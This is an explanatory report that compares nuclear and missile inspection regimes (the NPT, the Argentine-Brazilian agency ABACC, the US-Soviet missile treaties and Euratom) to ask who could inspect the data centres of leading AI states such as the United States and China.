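# Inspection of leading AI states by rivals, rotating national teams and excluded states

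## Who inspects whom when a few states hold a dangerous technology

In arms control, an inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a site on a state's territory to check whether that state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors have measured missiles at Soviet and American bases, and they regularly check stocks of uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear plants around the world. The states with the most dangerous technology have usually inspected others more than they have been inspected. When they did open military sites, they mostly opened them to each other.

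The same question arises for AI, because the United States and China build the most capable systems and several recent proposals would have states limit the development of such systems by treaty. An *incumbent* is a state that already leads in a technology that an agreement would restrict for others. An *excluded state* is one that the agreement would bar from the technology, or that does not have it. Inspectors could enter an excluded state under rules much like existing ones. It is less clear who would inspect the data centres of the two incumbents, and what those inspectors could see without carrying off secrets. Nobody has to decide this yet, because the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 include no verification (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026).

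### What inspectors add

Most verification starts with a *declaration*, the state's own statement of its sites, equipment and activities. A declaration helps even when the state is lying. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of intercontinental missiles. If Russia reported only a national total, a foreign government would need to know about many of the missile sites to disprove it. If Russia reported a number for each site, visiting one site could show that the report was false. The details in a false declaration can also expose it. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the IAEA concluded that Syria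 had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

States also watch each other from outside through *national technical means*, their own remote monitoring systems such as satellites and radar. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on these remote methods, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Satellites can count missile silos but are poor at showing what a closed building holds, so some treaties obliged states to open roofs to let the other side's satellites see the missiles. Baker adds that an image may be ambiguous and that a document from a national intelligence agency may be forged. Excluded states without good satellites must also rely on another government's account of what the images show.

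Inspectors on site can settle much of what images leave open, mostly by simple methods such as looking, counting, running a tape measure along a missile, or tipping a can of nuclear material to feel its weight. Radiation detectors and laboratory samples catch subtler cheating. Random selection and short notice make it hard for the host to hide evidence before inspectors arrive. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each family of nuclear treaties, but there were few known attempts at serious violation, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's older arrangements concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, which allowed Iraq to come close to building a bomb. Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the agency visit nearly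 any location in a state.

A *challenge inspection* is one that a state requests at short notice because it suspects a breach. Under *managed access*, the inspected state may cover or withhold sensitive items but must answer the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a host to shroud equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals. A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means.

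For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, chip factories and chip storage sites as the most straightforward method of verification, and one that states could use now. Such visits take a lot of labour and leave sites unmonitored in between. The same review cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. Its developers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A visit alone would therefore establish little if the host had set out to deceive the inspectors.

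Satellites and inspectors also work better together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images could help find hidden data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspect sites. Inspectors could compare a building with its declared plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

### Two classes of state

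The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), dated 1 July 1968, is the best-known agreement that sets different rules for states that already have a dangerous technology and states that don't. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

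Article III obliges these other states to accept *safeguards*, which use accounting, measurement, seals, cameras and visits to check that nuclear material stays in declared peaceful use. The safeguards cover all such material in all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five have no such duty, although they have voluntarily let inspectors into some civilian sites. The treaty requires them not to give other states nuclear weapons or help in making them, and Article VI requires them to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The treaty appoints no inspector to check that they keep either promise.

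The exemption has some logic, because safeguards exist to catch states that divert civilian material to weapons, and a state that may lawfully make weapons has less to hide. But the exempt states' nuclear industries also avoid the interruptions and foreign visitors that their competitors must accept, and everyone else has to trust the five to keep their commitments. The arrangement is also very hard to change, because the qualifying date for joining the exempt group has passed and any amendment needs the votes of all five. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

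Nearly all states joined the NPT despite its unequal terms, and the four that built nuclear weapons after it opened had either stayed outside it or, in one case, left. It is unclear whether the conditions for a similar bargain exist for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

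### How a limit on AI could repeat the pattern

Some AI proposals divide states less rigidly than the NPT does. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would let only parties to the treaty own or operate certain AI chips and chip factories, under international supervision. Any state could gain that right by joining, whereas the NPT set a cut-off date in 1967. Even so, a limit that holds every state at today's level would stop the leading states from advancing further but leave them with most of the chips, data centres and trained models, and other states would lose the chance to catch up.

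Inspection rules can also create inequality. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that more sensitive facilities might rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. This is reasonable for security, but the most sensitive facilities are likely to be in the United States and China, so most human inspectors would be sent to other countries even though the rule is the same for every state. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) considers a broad agreement that gives the leading AI nations permanent seats or extra decision-making power, which would privilege them in voting as well as in possessing the technology.

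Critics already say that AI rules without inspectors apply double standards. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes controls on computing power as "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. It argues that the thresholds that trigger regulation become barriers to local developers and leave them dependent on software and infrastructure from the North. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that authority over the rules is concentrated in a few leading AI nations and refers to technological colonialism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* warns that governing AI through a club of advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, which is also a standing complaint against the nuclear regime.

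Inspecting the leading AI states would partly answer the critics. The states that wrote the restriction would have to accept foreign inspectors themselves, and the others would get evidence that the leaders were respecting their own limits. The NPT never provided such evidence for disarmament. But the critics' main complaints are about who gets the technology and who makes the rules, and an excluded state that inspected an American data centre every month could still have no comparable one at home.

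Which states are inspected would depend largely on how big a computing cluster must be to fall under the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters, perhaps limited to randomly chosen chips or racks, so that inspectors can check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment without learning trade secrets. At present, such a rule would mainly affect the leading AI states. A lower threshold would make many more countries subject to inspection.

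### The possible inspectors

The obvious candidate to inspect a leading state is its rival. Under *mutual inspection*, two rivals examine each other's sites under the same rules. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. A rival has the expertise and a strong motive to look closely. It also has the most to gain from what it sees, and the rest of the world learns only what the two states choose to share. *Governing dual-use technologies* notes that bilateral agreements can avoid the gridlock of larger ones but may break down after an event such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

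States can instead set up a joint body to do the inspecting. It may serve two countries, like the nuclear agency that Brazil and Argentina share, or most of the world, like the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Baker puts the IAEA's verification budget at roughly $150 million for 2022. A joint body can also exclude nationals of the states in a dispute, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by barring nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. Staffing an AI agency would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the AI companies.

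With *rotating national teams*, states take turns sending inspectors under shared rules and quotas. This reduces the need for a standing agency and keeps any single rival from making all the visits. However, each team reports to its own government, and some governments will have better experts than others.

The last candidates are the excluded states. In *outsider inspection*, nationals of non-incumbent states inspect an incumbent, either directly or through an agency, so it can overlap with a joint body or a rotation. It answers the charge of double standards most directly. But an inspector from a state without the technology might learn how to build it, a risk that is smaller with rivals at the same technical level. Article I of the NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to assist a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, so they could hardly show such inspectors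 the inside of a warhead. For AI, the corresponding secret is the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

### What states have chosen so far

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements that records who does the inspecting. In April 2026 it held a two-day online research sprint in which more than 20 teams worked with the data (*AMC Data*). In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verified compliance mechanisms, which are arrangements for checking that a party is keeping its word. The parties' own inspectors do the checking in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements. Of the 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements, 53% use the parties' own inspectors, 26% use a body that the treaty created, and 21% use an existing outside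 body.

These sources were produced quickly at a short event, and they differ slightly. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 for the same 99 mechanisms. This difference does not change the shares. A more serious problem is that one treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so the 58 out of 61 do not represent 58 separate decisions by governments.

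Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the split by the number of states involved. Two states can organise visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also find that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. In the analysis by Chennery and colleagues, institutional inspectors get access to broader areas, while inspectors from rival states concentrate on examining particular items closely.

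Institutional bodies account for only 21% of all mechanisms in the data but conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when one state accuses another. That is plausible, but thirteen cases are few, and the data describe what treaties provide for, which may differ from what inspectors did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to invoke formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. The AI incumbents are themselves great powers, so a right to challenge them might well go unused. The same researchers propose that anomalies in the use of computing power trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

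*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the sprint, scores how demanding each agreement's verification is on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties score highest: START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, at 58.69, its successor New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The team concludes that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons, and attributes the high scores to political symmetry, since both sides could demand the same of each other. The ranking depends partly on the team's choice of weights, which count the independence of inspectors for less. Symmetry also does not explain the fourth-highest score well. That score, 48.82, belongs to the 2015 nuclear deal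 with Iran, under which several powers negotiated strict inspections of one state that had no right to inspect them in return.

None of these counts separates rivals from outsiders, because in a treaty with many members "the parties' own inspectors" may come from an ally, an adversary or a state that never had the weapon. The database can show that rivals nearly always inspect each other without an intermediary, but only the individual cases show how a state that has the technology behaves when inspectors come from one that doesn't.

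## How rivals have inspected each other

Rivals have opened sensitive sites to each other in very different circumstances. Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency in 1991 to check their civilian nuclear industries, when neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons when they sent their own inspectors to count each other's missiles. The South American agency has a far wider scope, since its inspectors visit every declared nuclear site in both countries. But it could mislead as a model for inspection between rivals, because the two governments had settled most of their disputes before its first inspection.

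### From a quarrel over dams to a nuclear agreement

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America, and both were developing nuclear technology outside international safeguards. Neither had joined the NPT, which both considered discriminatory. Their technicians got on better than their governments. A Brazilian engineer visited Argentina's Atucha nuclear power plant in 1973, and a delegation from the Brazilian War College followed in 1974. According to *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), an archival study of the origins of the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, the plant's director argued that they could learn from each other's reactors and answer foreign accusations that they wanted a bomb. Brazil's foreign minister made a similar case in a memorandum to President Ernesto Geisel, who wrote on it that nuclear cooperation would have to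 wait until the two countries had resolved other matters, including the Itaipu dam.

Brazil and Paraguay planned a hydroelectric dam, Itaipu, on the Paraná River. Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for its own project downstream, the Corpus dam. In October 1979 the three countries agreed on limits on water levels and construction that let both projects go ahead. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap 2022) reports that the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil then signed the first major nuclear cooperation agreement between their countries in 1980. Their experts also began to meet informally, but neither government gave up the option of building nuclear weapons.

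Relations improved again in 1982, when Argentina fought Britain over the Malvinas (Falkland) Islands. Brazil stayed officially neutral but took over Argentina's consular work in Britain, helped the Argentine navy with logistics and made it harder for British warships to refuel. The Argentine and Brazilian armed forces began to plan for threats from outside the continent and worried less about each other. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985.

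The new presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Iguaçu in November 1985. A technical group then met every month, alternating between the two countries, to develop a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The presidents visited the uranium enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987 and Iperó in Brazil in 1988. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the same process can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Both plants came out of secret programmes, so each government was showing the other the work that had caused the most suspicion.

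Sarney went no further because the Brazilian military resisted. In September 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime onto a planned nuclear test site in the Amazon to mark the end of Brazil's pursuit of nuclear explosives. In July 1991 Collor and President Carlos Menem of Argentina signed the agreement that created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

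Nearly twelve years passed between the dam settlement and that agreement, so ABACC is weak evidence that inspections can create trust between governments that have none. Reassuring each other was also only part of the purpose. Alfonsín's government wanted to convince the rest of the world that its programme was peaceful while staying out of the NPT, and both countries had foreign suppliers and critics to satisfy.

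### The models they turned down

West Germany made one of the earliest proposals in 1974, while negotiating to sell reactors to Brazil. Its diplomats suggested a regional body called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, which inspects civilian nuclear material in its European member states. SUDATOM would have started with Argentina and Brazil and could have admitted other South American states later. It would also have made West Germany's exports easier to defend. The Brazilian negotiators were unconvinced, and Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards on the joint projects instead.

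In 1977 Paul Findley, a member of the US Congress, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's facilities on site. Argentine diplomats liked the idea, partly because it might ease their difficulties with Canada, a major supplier that had changed its policy after India's 1974 nuclear test. Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative, and the US administration was also sceptical. Argentina's Alfonsín government returned to the subject in 1985 with a plan for bilateral control independent of the IAEA. A year later it revived the name SUDATOM for an organisation open to other Latin American countries.

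Argentina and Brazil came close to adopting direct inspection, in which each country's nuclear energy commission would have inspected the other's plants. The experts drafting the common rules in 1990 still expected this. Marco Marzo, who took part and later became ABACC's secretary, recalled that they were surprised when the two presidents announced that a separate organisation would carry out the inspections. Negotiators had realised that if one country's commission found a discrepancy at the other's plant, the finding could start a conflict between the governments. A joint agency could first handle the discrepancy as a technical matter.

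Both governments also hesitated to create a single regional authority like Euratom, so the national commissions survived and continued to train inspectors. A Brazilian safeguards expert compared the resulting agency to cotton packed between two crystals, meaning a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA that would allow inspection of Brazil's programme while easing fears of industrial espionage.

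### How ABACC checks a nuclear plant

The work starts with declarations under the Common System of Accounting and Control, the rules that both countries apply to all their nuclear material. In Argentina the national regulator collects and checks the plants' data, reports to ABACC and the IAEA, and arranges access for their inspectors, according to a notice from the regulator carried by ENULA. The American non-profit NTI describes three kinds of report. One lists every change in the stock over a period such as a month, and another lists what is physically present on a given date. The third brings these together in a balance for a longer period, such as a year:

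*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Suppose a plant opens the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. Its books should show 1,050 kilograms at the end of the year. If inspectors find 1,046, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. A small difference is normal, because scales are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The inspectors have to judge whether such causes can explain the difference.

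ABACC's secretariat turns the declarations into a yearly verification plan. On design visits, inspectors compare a plant's layout with the design information the country supplied. On routine inspections, they compare the reports with the plant's records and with the material itself. ABACC can also hold special inspections for serious discrepancies, in which it can ask for further information or access to additional places.

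Argentine inspectors go to Brazilian sites, and vice versa. Each government nominates people from its own nuclear industry, ABACC's commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full-time. Sonia Fernández Moreno, a planning director at ABACC, told Dunlap in 2014 that these teams know the technical details of the plants they visit, whereas IAEA inspectors may examine technology they know less well. That expertise makes cheating harder, but it would also help an inspector recognise a trade secret.

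At the plant, the inspectors audit documents, count items, measure nuclear material without damaging it, and check seals and cameras. They also take samples, which go to existing laboratories in the two countries because ABACC has none of its own. An Argentine laboratory may therefore analyse Brazilian uranium, and vice versa. The inspectors then return to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro to write their report. ABACC evaluates it and sends the result to the national authority of the inspected country.

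Argentina and Brazil share the management of ABACC equally. Each country names two of the four members of the commission, which sets policy and supervises the work. The secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its two most senior officials swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. According to a United Nations document on ABACC, the commission is responsible for telling both governments about any anomaly. If the commissioners split along national lines over a serious anomaly, neither side would have a majority.

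The IAEA provides an outside check on ABACC. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits and share some equipment to avoid doing everything twice, but the IAEA makes its own measurements and each body reaches its own conclusion. NTI notes that the IAEA would refer a case of non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA could therefore still expose a discrepancy that Argentina and Brazil preferred to ignore. Marzo recalled that it took three years to convince IAEA staff that ABACC could carry out serious technical checks.

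The system is weaker against undeclared sites. Checking for undeclared activities lies outside ABACC's original mandate, although in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Luers reports in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* that some experts would like ABACC to take on these checks and relieve the IAEA of some of its burden.

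### What the inspections amount to

Dunlap covers ABACC's activity in 2020. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) is the newest full account, and the agency has also published some totals for 2025.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Design visits | 70 | 61 | – |
| Inspector-days | 889 | 543 of inspection effort; 1,222 of availability | – |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |

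The inspector-days for 2020 and 2024 cannot be compared, because ABACC now separates days of inspection effort from days inspectors were available, and Dunlap does not say which of these the figure of 889 measures. The number of inspections has hardly changed.

Argentina and Brazil split ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year equally. ABACC carried out 184 inspections and design visits in 2020, so the budget works out to roughly $27,000 per visit, including headquarters and equipment. The full cost is probably higher, because the inspectors are on loan from jobs in the nuclear industry.

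In 2024 Brazil had 25 facilities under safeguards and Argentina had 50, but Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 days of inspection effort. From April to September the operators of Brazil's Angra 2 reactor moved used fuel into dry storage, and inspectors had to be there almost continuously. Largely because of this operation, the agency's total effort rose by nearly 40% over the previous year, or by 60% according to another passage of the same annual report. The agency can rely on cameras and seals between visits to most plants, but it needs many more people when a plant is moving its material.

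Few of ABACC's inspections are unannounced. It made 17 such inspections in 2024, 15 of them in Brazil. That year it also took 1,581 non-destructive measurements and had 1,265 seals applied. At the end of the year it owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries' plants. The material under its control came to 4,655 *significant quantities*, each roughly enough for a bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example). ABACC found no evidence of non-compliance that year. It has never had to deal with a proven diversion, so its record cannot show how the two governments would behave if one caught the other cheating.

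### The screens at Resende

The worst dispute over access in this system was between Brazil and the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges that its navy had developed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. The government argued that foreign visitors might copy its own design.

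Inspectors can learn a good deal about an enrichment plant without seeing a centrifuge. They weigh and sample the uranium that goes in (the feed), the enriched product, and the depleted remainder, known as tails. Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must balance:

*feed = product + tails*

*feed × its share of U-235 = product × its share + tails × its share*

Natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235. If a plant enriches it to 4% and leaves 0.3% in the tails, every kilogram of product requires about 9 kilograms of feed and leaves about 8 kilograms of tails. If the declared figures differ greatly from this ratio, some of the uranium has gone elsewhere.

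However, the balance covers only uranium that passes through the measuring points. An operator could connect an extra pipe, feed in undeclared uranium and draw off undeclared product, and the official books would still balance. An operator could also rearrange the pipes between centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. The IAEA therefore had good reason to want to see the pipework, even if it didn't need to know how the centrifuges worked.

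IAEA inspectors visited Brazil's centrifuge plant in October 2004, and Brazil and the agency reached a settlement in November. Brazil agreed to a form of managed access in which inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections leading to and from the centrifuges, while the centrifuges stayed covered. European centrifuge plants also limit what inspectors see of their machines.

Some analysts outside Brazil had suspected that the panels hid foreign technology. The settlement could not resolve this suspicion, because the inspectors' task was only to account for the uranium. Inspectors still work at the site under procedures ABACC and the IAEA apply jointly. In December 2025, ABACC held part of a course there for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA.

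The dispute took most of a year to settle, although Brazil had no bomb, had been under full safeguards for a decade and had a joint agency to act as a buffer. Commercial secrecy was enough to cause it. Brazil was also able to wait because the plant was not yet operating. If a government refused access to a working plant, inspectors could not follow what happened inside while the dispute lasted.

### Missile inspections between the superpowers

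The United States and the Soviet Union each sent its own inspectors, who reported to their own government rather than to a joint agency. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors visited the sites in 1988 to check the lists. The inspectors then watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991.

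The treaty also allowed short-notice visits to check that missiles had not returned. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team had to give at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival, but named the site only after it had landed. The host then had nine hours to take the inspectors there. That left little time to remove a large missile and its launcher, particularly when satellites might be overhead.

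The resident inspectors at Votkinsk had a narrower task. The factory there had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two looked much alike, so a banned missile might have left the factory disguised as a permitted one. American inspectors therefore watched the gate around the clock and measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They could have a few missile canisters opened each year and could X-ray those that left the plant, but they had no right to move freely through the workshops.

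The United States had no factory that posed the same problem, but it accepted Soviet inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The arrangement was formally equal but much more useful in practice to the Americans. In March 1990 the two sides quarrelled over how the new X-ray equipment at Votkinsk should operate. Before they settled the dispute, missiles left the plant without being X-rayed. The inspection rights ended in 2001, and neither country carried out an INF inspection after that. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

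START I, signed in 1991 and in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range nuclear weapons and left each side with thousands of warheads. Its inspectors therefore had to verify numbers at working bases. They checked declared data, watched the destruction of launchers and continued to monitor Votkinsk. Up to ten times a year, a team could choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, as long as inspectors could still see that the missile carried no more than the declared number.

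New START took effect in February 2011 with simpler rules. It allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight at places that held only non-deployed systems. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number, which inspectors could compare with the declared data. At a missile base, the hosts told the team how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the team picked one missile to check. The hosts did not know which missile the team would pick, so a false figure for any of them risked exposure. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to check objects that the hosts declared non-nuclear.

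The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when they suspended the visits in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The treaty expired in February 2026.

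### What mutual inspection has depended on

Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto told Dunlap that founding an agency like ABACC has three conditions: compatible technical systems, political and military leaders who have built confidence in each other, and willingness on both sides to accept strict inspection. The superpowers met the first and third conditions. Their relations had improved by 1987, but the two countries still aimed thousands of warheads at each other and wrote their treaties on the assumption that either side might cheat. Rivals can therefore inspect each other without deep trust, though without it the superpowers' inspectors had narrower tasks than ABACC's and could lose their access more easily.

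Mutual inspection seems to depend more on a rough balance between the two sides. Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium by the time they agreed on inspections, and each had reason to check that the other kept its word. Dunlap doubts that the model would suit the Korean Peninsula or the Middle East, where one rival has nuclear weapons and the other doesn't, but wonders whether it might work better between India and Pakistan, which both have them. The same reasoning suggests that the United States and China are better candidates for mutual inspection in AI than either would be with a state far behind. It also suggests that their willingness to inspect each other would depend on how close they believed they were. A government that thought it had a large lead would have more to lose from a visit, and one that was behind might suspect that inspection was meant to keep it behind.

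Inspected states have had different kinds of secrets to protect. ABACC's inspectors see no weapons, because Brazil and Argentina have none. At Resende, Brazil wanted to protect the design of its centrifuges, and it could cover them while inspectors tracked the uranium. Missile inspectors could count warheads under covers because the treaty limited the number of warheads and had no rule about their design. In both cases, inspectors could check compliance without seeing the secret. An AI agreement that limited the number of chips in a building might allow this too, but one that limited what a model could do would bring inspectors much closer to the secret.

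Missiles also suited inspection because they were large, took years to develop and came from a few known factories. A team at the Votkinsk gate could be fairly sure that no SS-20 had passed through it. AI chips are harder to track because they are small and made in very large numbers. Trained models are harder still, because anyone with access to one can copy it without moving anything through a gate. Missile inspection is a more reasonable guide to inspecting the large data centres that house the chips, since they are conspicuous and stay in one place, as missile bases do.

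ABACC borrows its inspectors from the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil, which gives it expertise at low cost. This would be awkward to copy for AI, because an American or Chinese agency that borrowed engineers from AI companies would be sending them to inspect their employers' competitors. The agency could use government specialists instead, as the missile treaties did, but the host would have to assume that they also worked for the other side's intelligence services.

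Disputes over other subjects can also disrupt mutual inspection. When Russia closed its bases to US inspectors in 2022, the United States could refuse Russian inspectors in return, but this did not restore its own access. No third party had the right to continue the inspections. Argentina and Brazil had agreed to inspections by two agencies, so either country would have to break with the IAEA as well as with its neighbour to shut inspectors out.

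## How Euratom inspects its members, including nuclear-armed ones

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, whereas governments supply them under the missile treaties and ABACC. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. Every member must let them into its civil nuclear plants, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. They inspect France today, and they inspected the United Kingdom until the end of 2020. Euratom therefore comes closer than the IAEA to compulsory nuclear inspection of nuclear-armed states, although its inspectors do not see the weapons.

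Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, mainly to build up a nuclear industry during an energy shortage. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains that they included inspections largely to satisfy the United States, which was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material and insisted that its exports remain traceable and in civilian use. Inspections were also a way to keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons. France had not yet tested a bomb when it signed, but Britain had when it joined the European Communities in 1973. Both accepted inspections as part of a larger economic bargain.

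### What Commission inspectors may do

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out Euratom's safeguards. The company or laboratory that operates a plant deals directly with the Commission. It must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics and keep records that account for its ores, uranium and plutonium. It also tells its own government what it has sent the Commission, but Mildenstein notes that the government has no right to intervene. The Commission must approve the chemical processes that plants use on spent fuel, and it can require owners to deposit surplus fissile material in stores under its supervision. The IAEA has no comparable power to authorise what operators do.

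The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. It must consult a state before an inspector's first visit, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits there. Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need for their checks. The state's officials may go with them but must not delay them.

If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union for an order to carry it out, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The IAEA has no court for disputes with states, and although its safeguards agreements provide for arbitration, nobody has ever used it.

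The Commission can punish an operator that breaks the rules with one of four sanctions, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- up to four months under outside administrators, whom the Commission and the state choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of its nuclear material

When a government is in breach, the Commission can issue a directive with a deadline for ending the breach. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission can go straight to the Court. In most other areas of EU law, it would first have to give the government a chance to answer the allegations.

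Operators know about most inspections in advance because, according to Mildenstein, diverting material from many installations, such as power reactors, is technically difficult. Inspectors made 82 visits with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020, and 62 in 2021. Britain's departure between the two years may account for some of the fall. On all these visits, inspectors look mainly for discrepancies in an operator's accounts and differences between the declared plant and the real one. They do not routinely take the environmental samples that could point to undeclared work elsewhere.

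The Commission replaced its detailed rules, which dated from 2005, with a new regulation that took effect on 6 July 2025. A 2022 evaluation had found that the old rules had worked but were gradually becoming less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed (European Commission, 2025). The new regulation extends reporting duties to more users of nuclear material, including sites for waste disposal and for dismantling old plants. It also ties the amount of reporting more closely to the strategic value of the material and promotes digital reports. Most of the new annexes apply only from October 2028, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of legislation from Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI.

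### Where civil inspection stops

Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate according to the intended use of material, so a French power station comes under the same rules as a Belgian one. But the article exempts material "intended to meet defence requirements" from inspection while a plant is specially processing it for defence, and afterwards once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption covers other military uses as well as weapons. Members without nuclear weapons must keep all their nuclear material under Euratom safeguards.

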